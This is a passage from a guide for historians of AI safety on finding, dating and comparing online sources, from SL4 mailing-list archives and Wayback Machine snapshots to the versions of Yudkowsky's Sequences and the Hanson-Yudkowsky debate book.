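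The old numbers can help find the three messages whose subjects are unknown. If the new archive kept the emails in the same order and lost none, the gaps between their numbers should be unchanged. If number 4935 is the old 0066, the other two July messages should be 4937 and 4967. If it is the old 0068, they should be 4933 and 4965, and if it is the old 0098, they should be 4903 and 4905. For March, the second, third and fourth messages should come 4, 8 and 13 places after the first. One lost or duplicated email would shift these numbers, so the sender, date and subject have to fit too.

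The rules page, now on Yudkowsky's own site, may offer a quicker way to reach the messages. It has four numbered links to the results of the first experiment and three to those of the second, matching the counts in his 2002 email. If the links lead to messages, the details above can confirm that they are the right ones.

The rules are harder to recover in their original form. The current page credits MIRI, a name the institute adopted in 2013, and includes a suggestion from Hal Finney under "Recommendations from readers". At least some of the text is therefore later than the version Yudkowsky linked to in July 2002. A historian needs a snapshot of the old sysopmind.com page to see that version. A dead address is still worth keeping because the Wayback Machine files its snapshots under the address the crawler visited.

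Trying variants of an address, such as with and without "www", can also help, because an archive may have a page under only one of them. The Internet Archive also has a service that finds the snapshot nearest a given date. Gwern asked it for the snapshot nearest to 1 January 1990 of a mailing-list page from September 2001, and it returned one from July 2011. A snapshot may not show what readers saw at the time.

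If no archive has the page, someone who read it may have kept a copy. In January 2002 Dan Clemmensen told the SL4 mailing list that his first short paper on the singularity was lost. Less than seven hours later the writer Damien Broderick replied "Not lost, I caught it" and posted the whole text of Clemmensen (1996), *Paths to the Singularity*, including its version number and the date of its last update. Gwern also had a copy of a 1999 paper on "Matrioshka brains", enormous hypothetical computers built around stars, after the original page stopped working and he could find no other copy online.

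### The field's main moves and closures

The table below lists the sites whose dead links a historian of AI safety is most likely to meet.

| Site | What happened | What survives, and who saved it |
|---|---|---|
| singinst.org | The Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013 and moved to intelligence.org | MIRI reissued some of the older papers |
| Overcoming Bias | The blog moved from TypePad to WordPress and later to Substack | LessWrong has Yudkowsky's posts, and MIRI published his debate with Hanson as a book |
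| LessWrong's old software | The relaunch replaced addresses containing "/lw/" | LessWrong kept the posts, and GreaterWrong, an independent interface to the site, also serves them at the older form of address |
| Arbital | Work on this site for explaining mathematics and AI alignment stopped in 2017 | The LessWrong team imported its pages in 2025 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | The Oxford institute closed in April 2024 | The Wayback Machine has snapshots, and some authors have papers on their own sites |
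| WebCite | The archiving service stopped taking new pages in 2019 | Its old snapshots have been available only intermittently |
| Felicifia | This utilitarian discussion forum closed | A static copy is on GitHub |

A single post can go through several of these changes. Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible* (2008), which describes the AI-box experiments, first appeared on Overcoming Bias, before LessWrong existed. It then had a "/lw/" address on LessWrong, and now has a newer one. A historian who searches only for links to one of these addresses will miss many of the people who cited the post.

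MIRI released the book of the debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, under a licence that lets anyone share it non-commercially with credit, so it doesn't depend on MIRI's website to survive another move. Reissues can mislead readers about a work's origins, though. The later edition of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* has MIRI's name on its title page, but he wrote it in 2001, when the institute had a different name.

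Someone also seems to have replaced the Singularity Institute's old web address throughout the SL4 archive, most likely so that the links would keep working. In Dai's mirror, the signature on Yudkowsky (2002), *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, dated 15 June, gives the address as intelligence.org, but the Extropians copy of his AI-box email, sent three weeks later, gives singinst.org. The software generated that Extropians page in November 2002 and the SL4 page in July 2013, after the institute had changed its name.

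That helped ordinary readers, but it altered the emails. A historian who relied on the mirror could conclude that the institute was using intelligence.org in 2002. The replacement may also have created addresses that never worked, if a page at singinst.org had no counterpart on the new site. The Internet Archive's copy of SL4 from February 2009 predates the name change and could settle what the emails' original text was.

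People used WebCite to protect their citations, but its short addresses ended in codes such as "5ur7ifr12", which don't identify the original page. If a footnote gives only the code and WebCite is offline, the reader has no address to look up elsewhere. A citation to any snapshot should therefore include the original address.

### Saving copies of the pages one cites

Gwern calculated in 2011 that even if only 3% of his links stopped working each year, about 16% would still work in 2070, his target date. He used one program to check every link on his site once a month. Another ran continuously, requesting that the Internet Archive and other services save the pages he linked to or visited, and downloading local copies. He wanted local copies because he often found that a missing page wasn't in any public archive. He cites a 2012 study which found that archives had copied fewer than 35% of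 common web pages.

The downloads took up little space. A year of browsing came to 30 to 50 gigabytes before he compressed it, and after about six years of compressing and pruning he had 55 gigabytes. But the downloads had gaps, because the program couldn't run JavaScript and sometimes got stuck or reached a page too late.

In 2020 Gwern changed his approach because repairing old links was taking too much time. His site now waits 60 days after he first links to a page, then saves a copy using SingleFile, a tool that opens the page in a browser and stores the result as one file. He looks at each copy himself, since a page can load properly for a reader and still save badly. Each check takes 10 to 60 seconds, and he does about ten a day. By March 2023 his archive covered 14,352 links and took up 47 gigabytes. At his stated pace, checking that many would take 40 to 240 hours.

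He argues that saving everything in advance is worthwhile if repairing a dead link takes more than two or three times as long as archiving a live one. This assumes that between a third and a half of the links will eventually die, which takes about 8 to 14 years at 5% a year. A history book should remain checkable for longer than that, and finding seven old SL4 messages takes far more than three times as long as saving them would have. The effort is probably wasted on a blog post that nobody will read next year.

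A historian with 300 online citations doesn't need all of Gwern's software. At his pace, checking 300 saved copies would take one to five hours. It makes sense to ask the Internet Archive to save each page as well, because a private copy is no use to readers if its owner loses it or dies.

Private copies have other limits. Gwern tells search engines not to index his, partly because the original publishers might object, so a web search for a lost sentence won't find it there. He also had a way to timestamp downloads cryptographically, to within about a day. A timestamp can show that a file existed by a given date and hasn't changed since, but it can't show that the file matches what the website served.

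## Dating an email, a post or a web page

The date in an email's header comes from the clock on the sender's computer, and a mailing list passes it on without checking it. The Extropians folder for August 2000 contains one email dated 25 July 1996 and another dated 7 February 2036. The archive evidently did not sort its mail by header date, but most likely by arrival, so the folder is a better guide to when an email was sent.

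Programs that set computer clocks over the internet count seconds from the start of 1900, and a 32-bit count returns to zero at 06:28 UTC on 7 February 2036. The time on the email dated 2036 is less than three hours after that, so the sender's clock had probably reset to near zero. The 1996 date is odder, because it is the day the public archive began. It may be a coincidence, or an old email may have ended up in the wrong folder. A researcher could search the messages of July 1996 for the same text.

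The best way to correct a header date is to read the lines that mail servers add. Each server that handles an email adds a line beginning "Received" above the existing ones, with the time on its own clock, so the lowest line is the earliest. If the sender's date is in 2036 and three servers recorded the morning of 14 August 2000, the servers' date is the right one. A sender can invent a date and even some of the lower lines, but can't control what later servers add. Hypermail pages usually leave these lines out, so this method requires a mailbox file.

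When the date in an email's header is wrong, a historian can estimate the real date from the neighbouring messages. If the archive numbered emails as they arrived, an email between two from 14 August probably arrived that day too. Checking five or ten neighbours on each side is safer, since any of them could also have been sent from a computer with a wrong clock. Replies narrow the date further, because an email must be later than the message it answers and earlier than any answer to it. But a line in a reply such as "On 7 February 2036, X wrote" doesn't help, because the replier's mail program copied that date from the same faulty header.

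Subject lines can show the earliest date an email could have been sent. In the August 2000 folder, some people replied to a digest without changing its subject, such as "extropians-digest V5 #238". If volume 5 covers the year 2000 and the list sent one digest a day, number 238 went out on 25 August, and the reply can't be earlier. The other two digest numbers in the folder, 213 and 219, would fall on 31 July and 6 August. All three dates fit the folder, so the guess about daily digests is probably right. Similarly, an email with "update on the Kursk" in its subject line must come after 12 August, when the Russian submarine sank.

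Software also garbled many dates around the year 2000. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2014) lists date errors in the headers of archived web pages, and old email programs could make the same mistakes. A year of "100" comes from a program that subtracted 1900 from 2000, so the historian adds 1900 back. A year of "2" means 2002, and the researchers found one-digit years as late as 2003.

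### Dates on forum posts

A forum's own server normally dates each post, so the author's clock doesn't matter. Imported posts are harder to date. LessWrong opened in 2009 but has essays by Yudkowsky with dates from 2006 onward, because the site kept the original dates when it copied them from Overcoming Bias. Those dates are right for the essays, but nobody could read or vote on them on LessWrong before 2009. An import can also give an old text the date on which someone copied it. The Arbital pages that reached LessWrong in 2025 are worth checking for this.

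Time zones can shift a post's date by a day. Forum software commonly stores times in UTC and converts them to the reader's time zone. If an author in California publishes an April Fools' joke at 6 p.m. on 1 April, a reader in London may see it dated 2 April and not realise it is a joke. The UTC time also falls on 2 April, so a historian has to convert it to the author's time zone to find the local date.

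The date above a post usually stays the same when the author edits the text, so it is good evidence that the post existed on that day but weaker evidence that any particular sentence did. If a commenter quoted the sentence on 3 May, it was there by then. If the post links to something that came out a year later, the author added at least the link afterwards. To learn more, a historian needs a copy that someone saved around the time of the post.

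### What a snapshot's timestamp records

A Wayback Machine snapshot usually has several parts. The crawler first saves the page's main file, which contains the text and layout. It also requests the page's images, stylesheets and scripts, and stores each with its own capture time. These files can be captured hours or days after the main file, partly because crawlers spread out their requests to avoid overloading a site.

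Each snapshot's address contains a 14-digit timestamp that gives the year, month, day, hour, minute and second in UTC. Ainsworth and colleagues studied a weather forecast page with the timestamp 20041209190926, or 19:09:26 on 9 December 2004. A table in their paper gives the time as 19:29:26, evidently by mistake, so it is best to copy the digits from the address.

A web archive's timestamp records when the crawler received the page's main file, but the author may have written the page years earlier. Some servers send a "Last-Modified" header with the date of the latest change, and the archive may have kept it. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, this header is usually reliable when present, but servers often leave it out.

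When someone opens a snapshot, the archive reassembles the page. It uses the copy of each image or script saved closest in time to the main file, even if that copy is years away. One archived weather page used 128 other files. The oldest was saved 1.8 months before the main file and the newest 8.1 years after it, and the archive had no copy of 34 others. The replayed page showed icons for cloud and a chance of rain alongside a satellite picture of clear weather saved nine months after the main file.

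A later copy isn't always wrong. Suppose the crawler saved the main file at time $T_0$ and an image at a later time $T_1$, and the image's Last-Modified date is $L$. If

$$L \le T_0 < T_1$$

then the image already existed in that form when the crawler saved the page. If $L$ is later than $T_0$, the image has changed, and the replayed page shows something that its readers in 2004 could not have seen. When there is no Last-Modified date, a historian can compare copies from before and after $T_0$. If they are identical, the image probably didn't change in between.

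Few replayed pages pass this test completely. *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015) found that at most 38.7% of the pages in its sample were consistent in time, and at most 17.9% were both consistent and complete. Using other archives to fill the gaps made pages slightly more complete but less consistent.

These figures overstate the problem for most of the early AI safety record. The text of a 1990s essay is in the page's main file, so a logo from the wrong year doesn't affect it. Charts need more care, and so do modern forums that load their text with a script, because that text may come from a separate file with a different date. The Wayback Machine's "About this capture" link shows when each part of a page was captured.

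Each click on a link inside the archive also moves the target date away from the one the reader first chose, as *Evaluating Sliding and Sticky Target Policies by Measuring Temporal Drift* (Ainsworth and Nelson, 2013) describes. Someone who starts from a 2003 copy of the Singularity Institute's home page could be reading a 2005 staff list two clicks later. The timestamp in the address is worth checking after every click.

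### Bounding the date of a change

Snapshots can date a change to a page even if nobody recorded it. If a sentence is missing from a snapshot at time $a$ and present in the next one at time $b$, someone added it at a time $t$ such that

$$a < t \le b$$

The same rule works for a removal, with the two snapshots reversed. If the archive has 500 snapshots, a researcher can find the change in at most nine checks by opening the middle one, seeing which half contains the change, and repeating. This shortcut can miss a sentence that someone removed and later restored, so it helps to open a few extra snapshots on both sides of the change.

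Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has a web page on how it meets its voluntary safety commitments. In the version last updated on 28 August 2025, the first heading about managing risk is "Responsible Scaling Policy", the name of Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks. In the version of 23 July 2026, that heading is "Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework", so Anthropic changed it at some point in the 329 days between the two versions.

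Other evidence can shorten the range. According to the newer version, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and it is unlikely to have appeared in the heading earlier. That leaves a range of at most 234 days. If a historian then found a snapshot from noon on 1 March 2026 (timestamp 20260301120000) that still had the old heading, the range would shrink to 144 days.

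The first two dates come from Anthropic, so the calculation assumes that the company changes the "last updated" line whenever it edits the page. Snapshots don't depend on that assumption. Anthropic has also put a saved copy of its commitments page online. The copy refers to "two private bug bounty programs", while the July 2026 version doesn't give a number, so the two are different versions. A company's own copy is useful for its wording, but the company chose which version to save.

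On 6 March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Anthropic had removed commitments it made in July 2023, during the Biden administration. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had found the change. Going by those two dates, the removal could have happened at any time in more than a year and a half, a range that snapshots of the page might narrow to days. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company still intended to honour its commitments. Snapshots can't show whether it did, since they record only when the words disappeared from the page. The words may also have moved to another address, so a historian should search the rest of the site before calling them deleted.

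The same method works on older material. The changes to web addresses in Dai's mirror of SL4 were almost certainly made between the Singularity Institute's renaming in 2013 and 17 July of that year, when hypermail last generated the pages.

A sentence's absence from a snapshot is evidence that the page lacked it only if the crawler saved the page properly, which is doubtful for pages that need JavaScript. Many pages have no snapshots. The Internet Archive found at least one snapshot for about 72% of the addresses in its sample. A page with a single snapshot gives only one end of the date range.

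### Deliberate changes to snapshots

The bounding rule also assumes that nobody has tampered with the snapshots. In 2017, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner showed in *Rewriting History* that people could change what readers saw in the Wayback Machine without breaking into its servers.

One method used archived pages that still load files from the live web. The archive rewrites the links inside a page so that the browser requests archived files, but the rewriting can fail if a script builds an address out of pieces of text. The researchers found a copy of the Reuters front page from 1 September 2011 that requested a script from projecthaile.com, a domain nobody owned any more. They bought the domain, put their own script there, and used it to replace a headline and picture on the archived page. They switched the script off once they had confirmed that it worked.

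Another way to alter an archived page relied on files that the archive had never saved. The owner of the missing file's domain could publish a new script at the old address and ask the Wayback Machine to save it. The archive would then use that script on a page from 2000, because no other copy was closer in time. Later copies could never displace it, so the researchers tried this only on their own test sites. A third weakness let code in an embedded frame, such as an advertisement, alter the rest of an archived page, which browsers prevent on the live web.

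To see how common these weaknesses were, the researchers loaded archived pages in an automated browser and recorded every file it requested. Lerner reports in a dissertation that 73% of 2,692 very popular sites were open to at least one attack, as were 80% of 7,000 sites from a broader sample. Only the owner of a particular domain could carry out each attack, so the danger was smaller than these percentages suggest. The researchers also tested 840 snapshots cited in 991 US legal documents. Of these, 57 could load files from the live web, and in 37 of the 57 an attacker could have changed the whole page. The researchers had no reason to think that anyone had done so.

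The Wayback Machine has since begun instructing browsers not to load live files into archived pages, which should block the Reuters attack. But in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) examined what owners can do to snapshots of their own sites, and found at least one weakness in each of the eight web archives they tested. An owner can recognise an archive's crawler and send it a different page, or plant code that lets them change the snapshot later. This is more worrying for historians than the Reuters attack, since the person with the best reason to alter an old page often still owns it.

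*Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (2017) recommends relying on the file the crawler stored rather than on how the page looks in a browser. It describes that file as extremely likely to be what the crawler received. Reading the stored file protects against scripts that rewrite the page on screen, but not against a website that sent the crawler a false page.

Comparing hashes of a page from two dates is of limited use for detecting changes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if even one character does. Nelson and Weigle, in a 2023 paper with colleagues, argue that hashes are unsuitable for checking whether public archived pages have stayed the same. One difficulty is that archives rewrite links and add material when they replay a page, so the hash can change while the stored file stays the same.

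A second archive is a better check. The television host Joy-Ann Reid said that hackers had added offensive posts to the Wayback Machine's copies of her old blog. The Internet Archive found no sign of tampering, and reporters found the disputed posts in the Library of Congress's web archive and on archive.today, so a hacker would have needed to break into all three. Of the two other archives, archive.today was the more independent check because it used its own method of capture, while the Library of Congress used the same method as the Wayback Machine.

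### Snapshots in court

American courts require supporting evidence before they accept a printout from the Wayback Machine as proof of what a website showed. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers a document must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they say it is. For a snapshot, that evidence usually comes from the Internet Archive's staff. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court accepted screenshots after the archive's office manager had explained how it saves pages and compared the screenshots with its records. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), another appeals court ruled that a judge should not have accepted an archived page as beyond reasonable question without such evidence.

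The Internet Archive also supplies a standard affidavit, which spares its staff from testifying in every case. According to the affidavit, the date in a snapshot's address applies to the main file, and images may come from other days. The affidavit attests to the archive's record but not to the truth of the page's contents. Historians don't need an affidavit, but they can follow the same practice by giving the full snapshot address and keeping both the stored file and a screenshot.

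### The case against archive.today

Archive.today is popular partly because it saves pages that other archives can't, but its operator is anonymous. In January 2026 the site began using its visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with traffic. Mitchsavl (2026) reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* that Wikipedia's editors opened a formal discussion on 7 February about whether to keep linking to the archive. Wikipedia had almost 700,000 such links, and many editors worried about losing sources that survived nowhere else.

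On 18 February evidence emerged that the operator had altered some snapshots, replacing one of their own aliases with the name of the blog's owner, Jani Patokallio. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today* describes the altered pages as copies of a third party's blog post that Patokallio had mentioned in an article. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* says the evidence suggests the aim was to discredit him. The discussion closed on 20 February with a decision to stop using the site and remove the links.

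One editor objected that this was a single case in unusual circumstances, and that the discussion had closed just over seven hours after the report of altered snapshots. Mitchsavl's dates put at least a day between the two events, so the two may have been counting from different reports. The objection about a single case is stronger, because nobody in that exchange pointed to altered snapshots outside the operator's own quarrel, and an AI forum post from 2015 is an unlikely target. But an operator who has changed one page can change others, and readers have no way to audit the collection. A historian can still use archive.today to find a lost text, but should look for another copy before relying on its wording or date. In the Reid case, setting archive.today aside would leave only the two archives that shared a method of capture.

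Websites can also block archives. During the dispute over Reid's blog, someone added an instruction to the live site that automatically hid all its old snapshots in the Wayback Machine. In August 2025 Reddit said it would limit the Wayback Machine to Reddit's front page, because AI companies had been collecting Reddit data from the archive. If a thread changed after that, a historian may find snapshots only from before the change.

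## Establishing which version of a text you have

A snapshot can show what one address displayed on one day. But many of the best-known texts on AI risk exist at several addresses and as ebooks and printed books, and these versions differ in wording, order and contents. A quotation from Yudkowsky's Sequences may come from a 2007 blog post, a 2015 ebook, a 2018 paperback or a web page that he edited in 2024.

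### The Sequences from blog to book

Only about half of Yudkowsky's posts belonged to the series that gave the Sequences their name, and some belonged to more than one series. He had a book in mind early on. *Rationality A-Z (discussion & meta)*, a dated list of LessWrong posts about the Sequences, includes his 10 June 2008 post with "Book Notification" in its title.

LessWrong's imported copies soon differed from the originals. In November 2010 a reader reported "weird characters" in them, probably damage from the import. In April 2011 another reader counted 96 bad links, which had been fixed according to a second post 20 days later. So in the spring of 2011 somebody edited posts from 2006 to 2009. To find out what Yudkowsky originally linked to, a historian needs a snapshot from before those edits.

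Readers also made their own editions. In August 2011 Paul Crowley released an ebook of Yudkowsky's blog posts in date order. One person read it thinking it was the Sequences, and realised the mistake only when they noticed that it included just one side of the debate with Hanson.

The official ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, came out in March 2015. Its editor, Rob Bensinger, counted 333 essays from the two blogs, 58 of them from outside any named sequence. He arranged them in 26 sequences, lettered A to Z, across six books. Four of the sequences were almost entirely new groupings of old essays, and he had substantially expanded, cut or rearranged seven others. His announcement marked the four in bold, which plain-text copies lose. They were probably "Fragile Purposes", "Lawful Truth", "Fake Preferences" and "Quantified Humanism", since the old index has no series like them. None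 of these four groupings is evidence that Yudkowsky had presented its essays together in 2008.

Sources disagree about how many supplementary essays the ebook has. Bensinger's announcement gives five, which Yudkowsky had written between 2003 and 2008 for his own site. But according to a LessWrong wiki page by Bensinger, in *Rationality*, and other editors, each of the six books comes with an introduction by Bensinger and a supplementary essay by Yudkowsky, which would make six. The table of contents settles the matter. It has an interlude after each of the first five books:

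- "The Simple Truth"
- "The Power of Intelligence"
- "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem"
- "A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation"
- "The Twelve Virtues of Rationality"

Those are the five essays, so the last book doesn't have one. The wiki's sentence is right about the introductions but wrong about the essays.

The ebook also changed some wording. A reader complained that it felt "neutered" and cited a passage about a character called Wulky, in which the blog's "mess around with Wulky's teenage daughter" had become "insult Wulky". The ebook is therefore a poor source for quotations in a study of the original blog's tone.

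### The revised edition and the current web copies

In December 2018 MIRI published print editions of the first two of the six books, along with revised digital versions. MIRI's *Announcing a new edition of “Rationality”* (2018) describes the new text as better suited to new readers and less concerned with "extreme fidelity" to the blog posts. The editors rewrote and reordered much of the opening sequence, "Predictably Wrong". They also cut all of "Against Doublethink" except one essay, "Singlethink". The old index lists six essays in that sequence, so they probably removed five. They added a glossary to each book, wrote out the important links so that they would appear in print, and dropped some minor ones.

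On *Rationality*, the landing page for the series, MIRI promised the other four volumes "over the coming months". The promise was still there in September 2026. A printed copy of the complete work is therefore not MIRI's revised edition. It may come from a reader who typeset the whole ebook as one volume of about 650 pages and published instructions for having it printed.

In February 2019 LessWrong replaced its posts from the first two books with the revised texts. Most of the remaining essays still have the older text. Every post keeps its original date, so readers can't tell from the date which version they are reading.

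The site readthesequences.com is closer to the 2015 ebook. Its *About this Site* page gives 2015 as the publication date, but that is when the book was published. Said Achmiz made the web version and announced it in June 2017. The site offers a compressed copy of everything on it, so a historian can easily save the whole text.

Titles and order can help identify a version. In the readthesequences.com copy, *Predictably Wrong* opens with "What Do I Mean By 'Rationality'?". On LessWrong's current contents page, *Rationality*, the first essay after the sequence's introduction is "Scope Insensitivity", and "What Do We Mean By 'Rationality'?" comes later. The old index also has "We", so that word alone can't distinguish the blog from the current page. The short title "Why Truth?" is better evidence of the current page, because the old index and the 2015 text both have "Why Truth? And…".

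### One essay compared line by line

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (November 2007) imagines a device, the Outcome Pump, that makes any specified outcome happen. Its user asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building, throwing her out. Yudkowsky argues that no wish is safe unless it includes all of a person's values. The table compares the current LessWrong text with the readthesequences.com copy and includes evidence from readers' comments and the errata list for the 2015 ebook.

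| Passage | LessWrong | readthesequences.com | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the opening quotation | A note signed "EY, May 2024" | No note | |
| What the device can do | "Outcome Pump, somehow happens" | "Outcome Pump somehow happens" | A commenter's quotation has the comma |
| The explosion | "BOOM!" | "Boom!" | |
| A comparison with arithmetic | "an Arithmetic Expert Systems" | "Arithmetic Expert Systems" | The errata list has the slip |
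| A list of hard moral cases | "Terry Schiavo" | "Terry Schiavo" | The errata list corrects this spelling in another essay |
| Near the end | "a path through time which leads" | "a path through time that leads" | A commenter's quotation has "which" |

The two commenters copied their sentences from the page, so their quotations are evidence that the LessWrong wording is older. Both copies misspell Terri Schiavo's name, which suggests that nobody carried the correction over from the other essay.

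The arithmetic slip is odder because, according to the errata list, it was in the first edition of the ebook, but it isn't on readthesequences.com, which gives the 2015 book as its source. Achmiz may have corrected it himself, or he may have worked from a later file. Either way, his site isn't an exact copy of the first ebook, so a historian who needs the ebook's exact words will need an original file. LessWrong still has the slip because the essay is in the third book, which MIRI never reissued.

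None of these small changes affects the argument, but the May 2024 note could seriously mislead a historian. In it, Yudkowsky objects to people who cite the essay as proof that he expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He writes that the example isn't literally about an AI, and that the essay concerns how complex human values are. The note appears above the text, on a page dated 2007. Software that collects posts and dates each sentence by its post would place this 2024 objection in 2007. It would also find the name "MIRI" about five years before the institute adopted it.

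Yudkowsky signed and dated the note, so a careful reader won't make that mistake. Apart from the note, the two texts differ only in punctuation, layout and a few small words, so he didn't rewrite the argument to fit his later account of it.

### What the comments add

The ebook, the printed books and readthesequences.com all leave out the comments. Under the essay on wishes, a reader named Eric objected that people would never build a technology whose effects they couldn't foresee. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough Outcome Pump could wish for more powerful ones, and that trial and error couldn't control the resulting "explosion of optimization power". This is a standard argument about self-improving AI, so the exchange supports his 2024 statement that the essay was part of a larger argument about superintelligence.

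LessWrong imported the old comments along with Yudkowsky's posts, and readers have kept adding to them. A later commenter on the same page discusses ChatGPT. People also voted on these posts years after they were published, which makes it harder to use the scores as evidence of how the posts were first received. Hanson's posts stayed on Overcoming Bias with their own comments, so the discussion of the 2008 debate is split between two sites.

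The Overcoming Bias and LessWrong copies of a post aren't always independent. At least one old Overcoming Bias address for a post by Yudkowsky now shows the LessWrong thread, with long comments cut off at the same points. A snapshot of Overcoming Bias from before its posts were imported to LessWrong would be a better check.

Comments can change too. Under a post from late September 2008, two replies address "Shane [Legg]", the AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind. Another Shane was in the thread, and soon after the first reply a commenter explained that "my comment was directed to Shane Legg", which would have been unnecessary if the surname had already been there. Somebody probably added the bracketed surname later to help readers, so even a comment with an exact timestamp may not have its original wording.

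### Separating slips from changed claims

The ebook's errata list sorts errors into "significant" and "minor" by how badly they could mislead a reader. But a historian needs to know whether a correction restores what the author meant or changes what the text claims.

Most of the significant errors are slips. In the essay "Conservation of Expected Evidence", the Kindle version had a comma where it needed a vertical bar. The correct formula is

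$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

where $H$ is a hypothesis and $E$ is a piece of evidence. With a comma, the second term starts from the probability that $H$ is true and $E$ is false, and then multiplies by the probability of $\neg E$ a second time. The PDF had the right formula. In another essay, the EPUB version turned $2^{2^{40}}$ into $2^{240}$. The first number has about 331 billion digits and the second has 73. Yudkowsky didn't hold different views in different file formats, so these are production errors. They do mean that "the 2015 ebook" may be too vague for a citation, which should also give the format. The files changed after release as well. MIRI replaced the Kindle file because its internal links didn't work, and buyers had to download it again.

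A few entries clarify a sentence without changing its claim. One probability puzzle began "I have four cards", which some readers might take to mean that the player holds four cards and then adds two more. The suggested wording is "there are four cards".

The entry on the Robbers Cave experiment is different because it questions the evidence. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys at a summer camp into two groups, and Yudkowsky wrote that the division was "quite sufficient" to start a conflict. The errata list notes that in an earlier experiment by Sherif the campers united against the experimenters instead, and it recommends citing the later study more cautiously than the book does.

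Anyone could add to the list and the entry isn't signed, so it doesn't establish that Yudkowsky made that retreat. The entry also lacks the "addressed" tag that the editors used for changes made in the files for the print edition. A historian would have to compare the essay in the 2015 and 2018 editions to see whether the text changed, and would need further evidence to show that Yudkowsky had changed his mind.

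### Reading an edit history

When LessWrong adopted the revised essays in 2019, Habryka added a way to see earlier versions, because readers had complained in many comments about problems that the new texts fixed. A small icon beside a post's date opens a list of versions, and the site marks comments written about an older one. He planned to offer the feature to all authors and to distinguish major revisions from minor updates and typo corrections. The list is the first place to look for a changed passage, but it probably omits edits made before the system existed, such as the link repairs of 2011.

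Wikis have kept fuller histories for longer. The Alignment Forum's wiki page about the ebook (Bensinger, *Rationality*) names Bensinger as its main writer, but its history shows that a user called Nlacombe added the link to readthesequences.com on 19 August 2017. Another user, Rick_from_Castify, added 71 characters on 25 November 2015 and removed 71 in September 2016. On the day of the first edit he announced on LessWrong that the audiobook was out of beta, so he was probably adding a notice about it. A historian would have to open the two versions to confirm this, because the character counts don't show what text changed.

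A recent edit doesn't mean that anyone has checked the rest of a page. The wiki page's last listed text edits are from September 2020, nearly two years after two of the print volumes came out, yet it still describes the volumes as planned for an unknown date. *Versioning prose*, a short essay on how websites record changes, points out that authors may not mean the same thing by labels such as "last modification date" and "last major revision date".

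### *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The reissued PDF, like that of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, has MIRI's name on the title page. A note below explains the name change, and the suggested citation correctly gives the Singularity Institute as publisher. A library catalogue that copied only the top of the page would list the wrong publisher.

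The first paragraph contains text from two different times. Yudkowsky writes that the information is current as of May 2004 and should last until late June, when he plans to have "an unexpected insight". In a bracketed update, he adds that the insight took two days and that the text still "isn't too far from the mark". He didn't date the update, which could come from the same week or from years later, so it can't show that he still held these views in 2013, when the institute changed its name.

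The rest of the document looks older than the reissue. It refers to "six billion lives", which was about right for 2004, but the world's population had passed seven billion by 2013. That is only one phrase, and a snapshot of the earlier web page would be much better evidence that the text is unchanged and might also narrow the date of the update.

### The AI-Foom debate as a book

The 2013 book of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky collects their blog posts from late 2008, with minor updates, corrections and extra citations. It also includes guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Each chapter keeps only the authors' own comments, sometimes shortened, and links to the original post for the rest. A reader can follow the two men's exchanges in the book, but needs the original posts to see how other commenters responded.

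A large part of the book dates from after the 2008 debate, including a transcript of a 2011 debate held in person, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. The transcript begins on page 431 and the bibliography on page 715, so the transcript and the material after it fill about 40% of the pages before the bibliography. Counting words in the whole book will therefore give the wrong answer about what the two men wrote in 2008.

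Even the chapters from 2008 may differ from what their first readers saw. On 16 November 2008 Hanson published "Friendliness Factors", a list of conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead of the others. Yudkowsky objected to a sentence that used "unfriendly" to mean "letting one competitor severely dominate all others", because he used the word for an AI's goals and behaviour. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. The chapter has the new wording, so Yudkowsky seems to be objecting to something Hanson never wrote. Part of the old wording survives in the book only because Yudkowsky quoted it in his comment.

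Yudkowsky also suggested factors including "trust-busting" and agreements to share the proceeds of risky projects. Hanson replied that he had added many of the suggestions to his list. The published list has entries called "Anti-Trust" and "Sharing Deals", which probably came from Yudkowsky, but it doesn't credit him. A historian who read only the chapter's main text could attribute some of Yudkowsky's ideas to Hanson.

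### How to cite a text with several versions

A citation should name the version, give that version's date, and give the date on which the historian read it. For the essay on wishes, it could look like this:

> Eliezer Yudkowsky, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", first posted on Overcoming Bias in November 2007. LessWrong text with the author's note of May 2024, read on 5 December 2026.

If the version has no date of its own, the citation should say so and give the address of a snapshot. The date of reading matters because a page can change again the next day, and because readers need it to interpret relative dates. The Alignment Forum's history of the wiki page lists one change as "1y ago", which readers of a saved copy can't interpret unless they know when it was saved.

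The right version to quote depends on the question. A snapshot of Overcoming Bias taken soon after November 2007 is the best source for what Yudkowsky argued that month. The 2015 ebook file, including its mistakes, is the best source for what someone learned from the ebook in 2016.

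## Working with deleted, moderated and retracted posts

Once an author or moderator has taken a post down, there is no current version to cite, so a historian has to work from the gap it left, other people's replies, and copies that readers kept for their own reasons.

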